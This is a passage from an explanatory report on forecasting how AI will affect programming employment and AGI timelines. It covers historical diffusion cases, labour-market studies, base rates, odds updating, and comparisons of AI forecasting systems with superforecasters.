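Finally, demand can reverse the expected effect. Cash machines took over much of the work of American bank tellers, yet the number of tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, gives the usual explanation: banks opened more branches because branches became cheaper and regulation changed. The machines still reduced the need for tellers, whose numbers would have grown dramatically if they had kept their share of banking jobs.

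### Electric motors and the J-curve

Reorganising work can take the longest. The best-known case is the electrification of factories, described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), which asked why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

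According to History News Network, one engine drove every machine in a steam-powered factory through belts, so owners stacked the floors around it. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread over a single floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and owners whose old buildings were still sound had little reason to replace them quickly.

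Manufacturing productivity accelerated only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. By then, just over half of factory power was electric. David calculated that the growth in electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

This is one case, and it doesn't imply that AI will take 40 years too. A software company can reorganise without constructing new buildings, and its programmers already have computers and an internet connection. But as in this case, a firm may gain little from a new technology while it keeps its old way of working.

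Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how such reorganisation affects the statistics. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm moves ten of them to designing new procedures. Statisticians count the ten workers' wages but not most of what they produce, because nobody buys it. Measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new procedures work, the 100 workers may later make 120 units, and a graph of measured productivity would then look like a J.

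The same dip appears when a firm wastes the ten workers' time. Weak productivity figures are therefore evidence of a coming boom only if the adviser can also see firms changing how they work.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. But they argue that those effects depend on how people use AI, and that more capable systems can't remove the limits on use because those limits lie mostly outside the technology.

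In slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides AI's path to impact into capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation. In coding, a language model is the capability and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters make simple apps with it, and adaptation might eventually bring software tailored to each person. Early use can be widespread but light. In 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

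In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to programming. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has greatly shortened the second part, they say, but not the other two. They cite a 2019 review of studies that found developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, output per developer would rise by 10% at the low figure (1 ÷ 0.91) and by 156% at the high one (1 ÷ 0.39). The range is too wide to settle the argument, but even at the high figure people would still have plenty to do.

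People may like the essay mainly because they want it to be true, as the 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests, but that doesn't make it wrong. A better objection is that capable AI could help install itself. An AI system might connect itself to old software, write the tests and train the staff, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI workers as able as people would be easier to take on than new employees, because they could read all of a company's documents within minutes.

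This would greatly shorten integration and training, but it would do less about liability or a manager who doesn't want a smaller department. It also assumes a system good enough to do the installing, so it applies more after the capability half of the example claim comes true than before.

The other reply is that AI is already spreading unusually fast. By July, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of $100 billion a year, and they rarely spend that much on something they don't use. That is less than 1% of the roughly $15 trillion a year that American employers spend on pay and benefits, so AI could be spreading fast and still have had only a small effect on jobs so far.

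User numbers are harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a famous chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in two months, because curious people trying a free website have not yet changed how they work. They add that it had only about 200 million a year later. But they were writing in September 2025, when OpenAI was reporting about 700 million weekly users, so growth had sped up again. Their evidence about how people used the product is better. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT select the model automatically, so in this case a change to the product removed much of the barrier created by habit.

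Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, their whole account will probably be wrong, not just parts of it, and that such a failure is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They decline to say what 2035 or 2045 will look like. An adviser can therefore use their account to understand the obstacles, but not to date when those obstacles will be overcome.

### More code, slightly more software

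The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI in early 2031. But the survey counts a two-person shop and a giant retailer as one firm each, and a firm can answer yes if a single employee uses AI to draft emails. Advisers also need to check the question's wording, because in late 2025 the Bureau broadened it from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any part of the business, and the share jumped from about 10%.

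Adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on their own projects, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. A company that asks its staff how much AI helps them may therefore conclude that it saves time when it actually slows them down.

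The trial was small and used tools that are now old. In METR's later repeat, developers were somewhat faster with AI, but the margins of error included no effect.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared what each developer did after adopting an AI tool with what a similarly active developer did from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because a match from the week of adoption might have been using AI privately. The table shows the effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

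| Measure | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 1,600% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions) | 30% |

Developers choose when to adopt a tool, perhaps at the start of a busy period, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule out such timing effects by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity and running the same test on tools without AI.

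They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. In a simple version where code (X) and human review (H) have equal weight, finished output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and review both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because the reviewers can't keep up.

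The limit that review places on releases is not fixed, though. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three generations together raised them by 30%. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to depend partly on whether future systems write code that needs less review or take over later stages themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite the same study to support their case, think better capabilities will not remove the bottleneck. If releases rose as steeply as the amount of code, that would be strong evidence against their view.

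Even software that is released may go unused. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. These marketplaces exclude software that companies write for their own use, for which demand may be much greater.

Estimates are lower for programmers in general than for adopters of the newest tools. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used 30 million commits by 160,000 developers to estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised quarterly output by 3.6%.

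### Young workers and their rival explanations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

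Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% across all ages, compared with 6% overall, so the frequent reports of a 19% fall in jobs are wrong. Experienced workers showed no gap comparable to the one among young workers. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them.

Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily in the pandemic stopped doing so. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work and interest rates. It also kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. However, it shrinks after adjusting for the education an occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the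 payroll data. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain "beginning in 2022", but ChatGPT was not released until November of that year.

Crane and Soto provide more direct evidence for programmers of all ages. They define coders as people in occupations that rely heavily on programming, about 5.7 million Americans in 2022. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards. To test whether a slump in technology companies explains the slowdown, they calculated how many coders there would be if coders had kept their usual share of each industry's workforce. Actual growth was about three percentage points a year slower than this calculation implied, so something had reduced demand for coders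 in particular.

AI is a plausible cause, but a statistical test dated the break to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. From 2022, American firms also had to spread their tax deductions for research, including developers' pay, over several years. That change affected coders more than their colleagues, so the comparison within industries can't fully remove its effect. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. If the tax change was the main cause, coders' share of employment should have begun to recover since then.

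Layoff announcements are weaker evidence. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining cuts because it sounded better than financial trouble. Since March 2025 New York has asked companies whether automation contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report automation, and the form doesn't cover people they never hired.

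### Fifteen trillion dollars or one per cent

In 2017 the consulting firm PwC forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, making it up to 14% larger than it would be without AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that over ten years AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% and output by roughly 1%.

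Acemoglu's productivity figure is the product of four numbers. AI can affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their share of the economy. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. AI will save 27% of the labour cost of each task, and labour is about 53% of the total cost.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Suppose instead that AI can affect 60% of tasks, firms use it for 60% of those, and it halves the labour cost. The same formula gives 9.5%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how widely and how soon firms will use AI, rather than about the formula.

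Acemoglu took the 27% labour saving from early experiments with writing and customer service. Releasing 30% more software per developer means about 23% less labour for each release, which is close to his figure, even though his figure looks too low beside the 180% rise in commits. His assumption about profitable use is more open to doubt, because he based it on studies of older technology. He also leaves out most of the value of new products and scientific discoveries.

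PwC included new products in its estimate, and $9.1 trillion, more than half of the total, comes from people consuming more and better goods. It assumed firms would adopt AI widely enough by 2030 to deliver those goods. *The AI Expertise Crisis* objects that such models treat changes in law, procurement and professional standards as minor details, when these can take decades. The essay gives no figure of its own, so it can't show how much PwC should have lowered its estimate to account for these delays.

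Nobody will be able to score PwC's forecast directly in 2030, because it compares the actual economy with an imaginary one without AI. An adviser given such a forecast can ask for the assumed share of firms using AI in 2026 and check it against the Census survey.

### A fifth fewer programming jobs by the end of 2028

For AI to remove a fifth of programming jobs by the deadline, all of the following would have to happen.

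- AI systems do long projects for paying customers. The trend in METR's tests points to April 2028, or December 2029 if real work keeps lagging behind the tests.
- Employers outside the technology industry adopt them too. By Crane and Soto's figures, more than half of American coders work in industries where at most one worker in ten is a coder.
- The systems save much more time than people spend on briefing and checking them.
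- Customers don't buy enough extra software to keep the programmers busy.
- Employers cut their staff within months of the gain.

The third and fourth conditions interact. If output per programmer is multiplied by g and prices fall by the same factor, customers buy g^ε times as much software, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly customers respond to a lower price. The number of programming jobs is then multiplied by g^(ε−1).

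| Output per programmer | Jobs if ε = 0 | Jobs if ε = 0.5 | Jobs if ε = 1.5 | A fifth of jobs go if ε is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | −23% | −12% | +14% | 0.15 |
| 2 times | −50% | −29% | +41% | 0.68 |
| 3 times | −67% | −42% | +73% | 0.80 |

If every programmer's output rose by 30%, as adopters' releases did, a fifth of jobs would disappear only if lower prices barely increased demand. If output per programmer doubled, that many jobs could disappear even with a much larger increase in demand. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is highly elastic, which would mean more jobs, but Crane and Soto think this is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to invent uses for cheap software. Over two years, productivity may rise before demand catches up. The table also leaves out growth in demand that isn't caused by lower prices, which would offset some of the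 losses.

Time is the tightest constraint. Suppose 8% of programmers leave the occupation each year and employers replace none of them. Headcount then falls by about 5% in eight months and 15% in two years. If the capability arrives in April 2028, a 20% fall by December would require mass layoffs or a hiring freeze that began long before April.

Employers may well start cutting jobs before they put AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. They think this shows that executives believe misleading stories. But even if the executives are mistaken about AI, the programmers who lose their jobs still count in the minister's statistics.

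Current figures are far from the claimed fall of a fifth in two years. That would mean losing about 10.6% of jobs a year, while American coder employment was still growing by about 1% a year at the start of 2026. If AI caused the whole three-point slowdown in growth, its effect would have to become between four and five times as large, starting now, to produce that fall. The gap for young workers affects the total less than it seems to. Crane and Soto put 22-to-25-year-olds at about 7.6% of the American workforce, and if their share among programmers is similar, losing 19% of them would cut the headcount by about 1.4%.

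The result also depends on who counts as a programmer. In *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, DeLong points out that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, and 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers by 2025. A count of programmers alone would show that half the jobs had gone, although the two groups together had grown fivefold. The minister's statistics could show a similar fall by 2028 if employers merely changed job titles, so the adviser should write down now which occupations the claim covers.

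## Combining the evidence into one probability

The minister still needs a probability for each half of the example claim. A good way to estimate each one is to start with how often similar things have happened, then adjust for how this case differs.

### Base rates and comparison classes

A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases. Suppose national statistics cover 400 occupations over ten two-year periods, or 4,000 cases, and employment fell by a fifth or more in 120 of them. The base rate is then 3%, which is the best starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about programming or AI. The counts in this example are invented.

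But most of those occupations faced no new technology, so the adviser might look only at cases where a machine had just become able to do an occupation's main task. If employment fell by a fifth in three of 20 such cases, the base rate is 15%. These occupations resemble programming more closely, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Choosing a comparison class usually involves a trade-off between the number of cases and their similarity.

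The choice of reference class can change the probability a great deal. About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions for the year 2000 came true, but about 80% of those on computing and communications did. An adviser could pick whichever class gives the number they want for the software half of the claim. Advisers can reduce this risk by choosing the class before looking up the results, then trying a second class to see how much the answer changes.

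As with famous dismissals, the cases must come from a full list, not from memory. Data on very small occupations can also be misleading, because a single employer closing may eliminate a fifth of the jobs.

### When there are no past cases

AGI has no base rate of this kind because nobody has built it. Dividing zero successes by 70 years of research gives a probability of zero, and the same calculation would have ruled out powered flight in 1902. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which makes the chance of success in the next year 1/(n + 2) after n failed years. But this rule implies that researchers starting in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out.

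Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the 50% with a more plausible first-year chance, f. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/f + n)

Davidson counts from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, so n is now 70. If f is 1/300, the chance for next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance of failing ten years in a row is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379. The neighbouring terms cancel to leave 369/379, so the chance of success within ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%.

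| First-year chance (f) | Even odds of success within | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year of starting | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | About 100 years | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | About 300 years | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | About 1,000 years | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The second column makes f easier to judge. Someone who picks 1/300 is claiming that, in 1956, AGI had about an even chance of taking more than 300 years. Seventy years of failure hardly changes that forecast, lowering the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. "They have been promising this since the 1950s" is therefore weak evidence against AGI in the next decade. A very low forecast has to rest mainly on a belief that the problem was extremely hard from the start.

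Davidson also tried counting attempts by research effort or computing power instead of by years. Each 1% rise in the total research done so far, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, then counts as one more attempt. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown at least fourfold a year since 2010. Because these 1% rises compound, a year of fourfold growth counts as 139 attempts, compared with 34 for a year of 40% growth. The table shows how this changed Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

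| What counts as an attempt | Low f | Central f | High f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the three, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and reached an overall estimate of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

Critics mostly object to f. Davidson chose it by looking at groups such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and inventions that transformed work. He accepts that this is highly subjective and that other people would get different results. The values he finds hard to rule out span a factor of 60, from 1/3,000 to 1/50. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, calls the whole method useless, arguing that research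 has no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a probability.

That is too harsh, because the method is a reasonable check on anyone who starts at 0.01% or 90%. But it can't show whether 3% or 15% is the better estimate, and by design it leaves out how close researchers are to the goal. Epoch AI therefore advises against it where someone can measure the fraction of progress already made. METR's time horizon is such a measure for the software half of the example claim, so the adviser should start from its trend instead.

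### Updating by odds

New evidence should move a probability by an amount that depends on how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the adviser puts the probability of the software half of the example claim at 20%, and METR then reports an 80% time horizon of at least 34 hours for June 2027, which is what doubling every four months would produce. The adviser thinks a horizon that long has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 15% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1 and the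 probability to 50%.

If the reading falls short, the ratio is 40% to 85%, or about 0.47, and the probability drops to about 11%. The adviser sees a 24% chance of a high reading, so the average forecast after the reading is 24% of 50% plus 76% of 11%, which equals the original 20%. This average always equals the current forecast, so somebody who is already sure that next year's evidence will raise their forecast should raise it today.

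The likelihood ratio requires two estimates, and people often make only one. A promoter may say that an impressive demonstration is what we would expect if AI were about to replace programmers, without considering that companies would also give impressive demonstrations if it were not. If the demonstration has a 95% chance in the first case and an 80% chance in the second, the ratio is only about 1.2, which raises a 20% probability that AI is about to replace programmers to 23%.

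### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose that METR publishes its high reading, the company that built the system announces the result, and a newspaper reports that forecasters have moved their dates earlier because of it. An adviser who gives each of these a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies the odds by 64 and raises the probability from 20% to 94%. But all three reports rest on the same measurement, so the adviser should multiply the odds by 4 only once, which gives about 50%.

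More often, pieces of evidence overlap only in part. For example, a second company may reach the same horizon a month later. The adviser should estimate how probable this was *given that the first company had already done it*, both if the claim is true and if it is false. If those probabilities are 90% and 75%, the second result has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, even though its ratio would have been 4 on its own.

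Much of the evidence about AI overlaps. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies' forecasts and spending can reinforce each other, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. They also warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Ten forecasts that all extend the same line on METR's chart are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

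Base rates can cause the same error. If the adviser chose the 20 cases of occupations threatened by machines *because* AI can now write code, the 15% already reflects that fact, so the adviser can't also use it as a reason to raise the estimate.

### Robust signals and strong evidence

Sarma and colleagues rank the signals that people commonly cite about AGI by how consistent and independent they are.

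| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | Computing power is necessary but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions vary, and participants are not representative |
| Scaling laws (models improving predictably with more computing power and data) | Medium | New designs or training methods may break the pattern |
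| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and diffusion is poorly understood |

The high rating for dates moving earlier is the most debatable. The shift is large. The median in the main survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and the Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But these groups watch the same models and read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranking is also a judgement, not a calculation, and it comes from a report that language models mostly drafted and researchers directed and checked.

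The ratings do not measure how accurately a signal predicts a date, though an adviser could easily misread "high" as "strong evidence that AGI is near". Suppose AI companies have a 95% chance of increasing their spending in 2027 if the software half of the example claim is true, and an 85% chance if it is false. The increase would be easy to verify, but its likelihood ratio is 1.1, so it would raise a 20% probability for that half of the claim to only 22%. Data on investment and computing power are more useful for judging whether a trend can continue.

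The low rating for specific dates is a good reason not to start from anyone's predicted year. The low rating for economic forecasts fits their poor past accuracy.

### The example claim in numbers

All the inputs below are illustrative. They show the method, and an adviser with better information should replace them.

Two members of the adviser's team estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, AI systems will complete software tasks that take a person 167 hours with an 80% success rate. They agree beforehand that the tasks must be like METR's. For this to happen, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete at that rate would have to double about every 5.5 months from its May 2026 level.

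The first colleague trusts the recent trend. She expects a doubling time of four months and gives a two-thirds chance that it lies between 2.2 and 7.3 months. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her estimates imply a 70% chance that the doubling time is 5.5 months or less.

The second colleague trusts the longer record, in which the horizon doubled every 6.8 months. With the same proportional uncertainty, he gets 36%. He also thinks there is a 45% chance that something will stop the trend first, such as a shortage of computing power or of good tests to train on, so his answer is 0.36 × 0.55, or 20%.

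The adviser has no reason to prefer either colleague's forecast and so combines them by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

√(2.33 × 0.25) ≈ 0.76, which is a probability of about 43%

A simple average would have given 45%. The two methods differ more when a forecaster is nearly certain. For example, forecasts of 99% and 50% have a simple average of about 75%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 91%. The geometric mean gives more influence to confident forecasters, which helps if they know something but hurts if they are overconfident. It also fails if any forecaster says 0%, because the combined forecast is then 0% whatever the others think.

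For the jobs half, the adviser estimates two conditional probabilities. If the capability arrives in time, a fall of a fifth in programming jobs has a 15% chance. If it does not, the fall has a 3% chance, because of a recession or because employers cut staff in anticipation. The overall chance is

0.43 × 0.15 + 0.57 × 0.03 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

The chance that both halves come true is 0.43 × 0.15, or about 6.5%. The next table changes one input at a time.

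| Change | Jobs fall by a fifth | Both halves come true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6.5% |
| Capability 20% instead of 43% | 5% | 3% |
| Capability 70% | 11% | 10.5% |
| Jobs fall with the capability 5% instead of 15% | 4% | 2% |
| Jobs fall with the capability 30% | 15% | 13% |
| Jobs fall without the capability 1% instead of 3% | 7% | 6.5% |
| Jobs fall without the capability 6% | 10% | 6.5% |

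The jobs forecast ranges from 5% to 11% depending on which colleague's view of the trend the adviser uses. It ranges from 4% to 15% depending on the chance that employers cut jobs once they have the capability, and the adviser knows much less about that chance. The adviser would therefore improve the forecast more by spending a week asking large employers what they would do with such a system than by spending another week on METR's chart.

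The definition matters even more. If the minister means projects that customers choose, and performance on real work lags performance on METR's tests by the five doublings that Naam's comparison implies, the horizon would have to double every three months. By the same method, the first colleague's 70% would fall to just over 30% and the second's 20% to about 5%, which would combine to about 13%. The adviser would also have to raise the 15%, because a system that can do customers' projects threatens more jobs than one that only does well on tests.

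### What makes forecasters more accurate

The best evidence on forecasting methods comes from the Good Judgment Project, run by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues. From 2011 to 2015, it competed in a tournament held by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, to find better ways of predicting world events. The project randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training, so differences in accuracy between the groups are good evidence of how teamwork and training affect forecasts.

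The training took about an hour and taught people to use comparison classes, average several estimates and look for evidence against their own view. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year.

Mellers and colleagues (2015) found that people who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.5. The forecasters chose how often to update, so part of the correlation may exist because keen and able people update more. Later work on the same data found that the best forecasters made many small changes rather than large swings.

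The project then pooled the forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the result further from 50%. That last step makes sense when forecasters have different information. Suppose two people start at even odds and each finds separate evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, and arrive at 84%, while averaging the two forecasts would give 70%. If both people had read the same report, 70% would be right. The adviser should therefore ask why two people agree before treating their agreement as a reason for more confidence.

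According to Tetlock and Gardner, the project's pooled forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Those figures reflect the project's whole method, including its selection of the best forecasters, so they don't show how much weighting alone helped. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) better isolated the effect of pooling. They found that a plain average of people's forecasts was less accurate than a prediction market, but team forecasts became more accurate than the market after weighting and adjustment.

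A small office can copy much of this by having three or four people write down their probabilities separately, compare reasons, revise, and pool the results. Writing before any discussion matters because otherwise the minister's favourite adviser will probably set the number and everyone else will adjust it slightly.

Most of the project's questions came due within a year, and long forecasts are harder. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. On subjects where specialists had no advantage in shorter forecasts,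 accuracy also fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead.

Expertise can therefore help with forecasts decades ahead, but only on some subjects, and nobody has shown that AI is one of them. The project's methods are well worth using for a claim about 2028, but an adviser judging a claim about 2050 should stay closer to base rates and give a wide range.

### AI systems as forecasters

Advisers can also ask an AI system for a probability. These systems usually combine a general language model with a program that searches the news, breaks the question into parts and averages several answers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer Scott Alexander describes asking one for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Its estimate of 7% took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's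 was 5–10%.

That agreement is encouraging, but no one will know the answer until 2040. The two systems may also run on similar models and use the same websites, so their forecasts may not be independent.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions that do have answers. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead and that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on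 market questions.

"Parity" here means that the institute could not detect a difference. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large would appear by chance 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The result is compatible with equal accuracy or a modest lead for either side. The institute says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that its comparison becomes less reliable over time because the superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

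Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* puts more weight on these weaknesses. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its points are sound. The superforecasters in the comparison worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating account for much of their accuracy. One respondent to an earlier survey, described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, said that if enough AI systems keep taking the test, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

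Copying is the more serious problem for an adviser. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, compared 527 entries with the prices shown to forecasters. It found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest.

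Dominus also compared ForecastBench's own basic models with and without the market price, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems have search tools that these models lack, so they presumably do better without the price. But an adviser usually needs help with questions that have no market price, such as the minister's, and a high rank on ForecastBench is weak evidence of skill at those.

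Metaculus compares bots' forecasts with new human ones. From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals could read one another's forecasts and comments, so they worked more like the Good Judgment Project's teams. Metaculus reports that the professionals led by 1.25 points a question, too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual outcome. A 20-point lead therefore means that the professionals typically gave that outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a 1.25-point lead means about 1% more. Scored individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

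The two comparisons together suggest that the best AI systems are now close to the best people on questions whose answers will be known within months. That makes them useful, since few ministries can hire a team of superforecasters for every question. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because the remaining error is mostly due to chance. Results from the next year or two should test this prediction.

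Neither comparison provides much evidence about slow changes across a whole society. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. Alexander, whose allies are campaigning for such a treaty, didn't accept the figures because he thought the question was unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well. He admits that this was also the first time their forecasts had seriously conflicted with his views. An adviser can avoid this difficulty by deciding which questions to trust a system on before seeing its answers.

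For the example claim, once the team has written down its own numbers, the adviser could use an AI system mainly to find comparison classes, missing evidence and arguments against the team's view. At $8 a forecast, the adviser can also afford to ask, in several wordings, for the chance of each half of the claim, of both together, and of a fall in jobs with and without the capability. If the system gives the whole claim a higher chance than the jobs half alone, or if its answer goes from 5% to 20% when the adviser replaces "programmers" with "software developers", its forecast deserves very little weight.

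## Turning a probability into advice

The adviser's team has given the software half of the example claim a probability of 43% and the jobs half 8%. The minister still has to understand those numbers and decide what to do. Officials often make probabilities harder to understand by replacing the numbers with words.

### What readers take the words to mean

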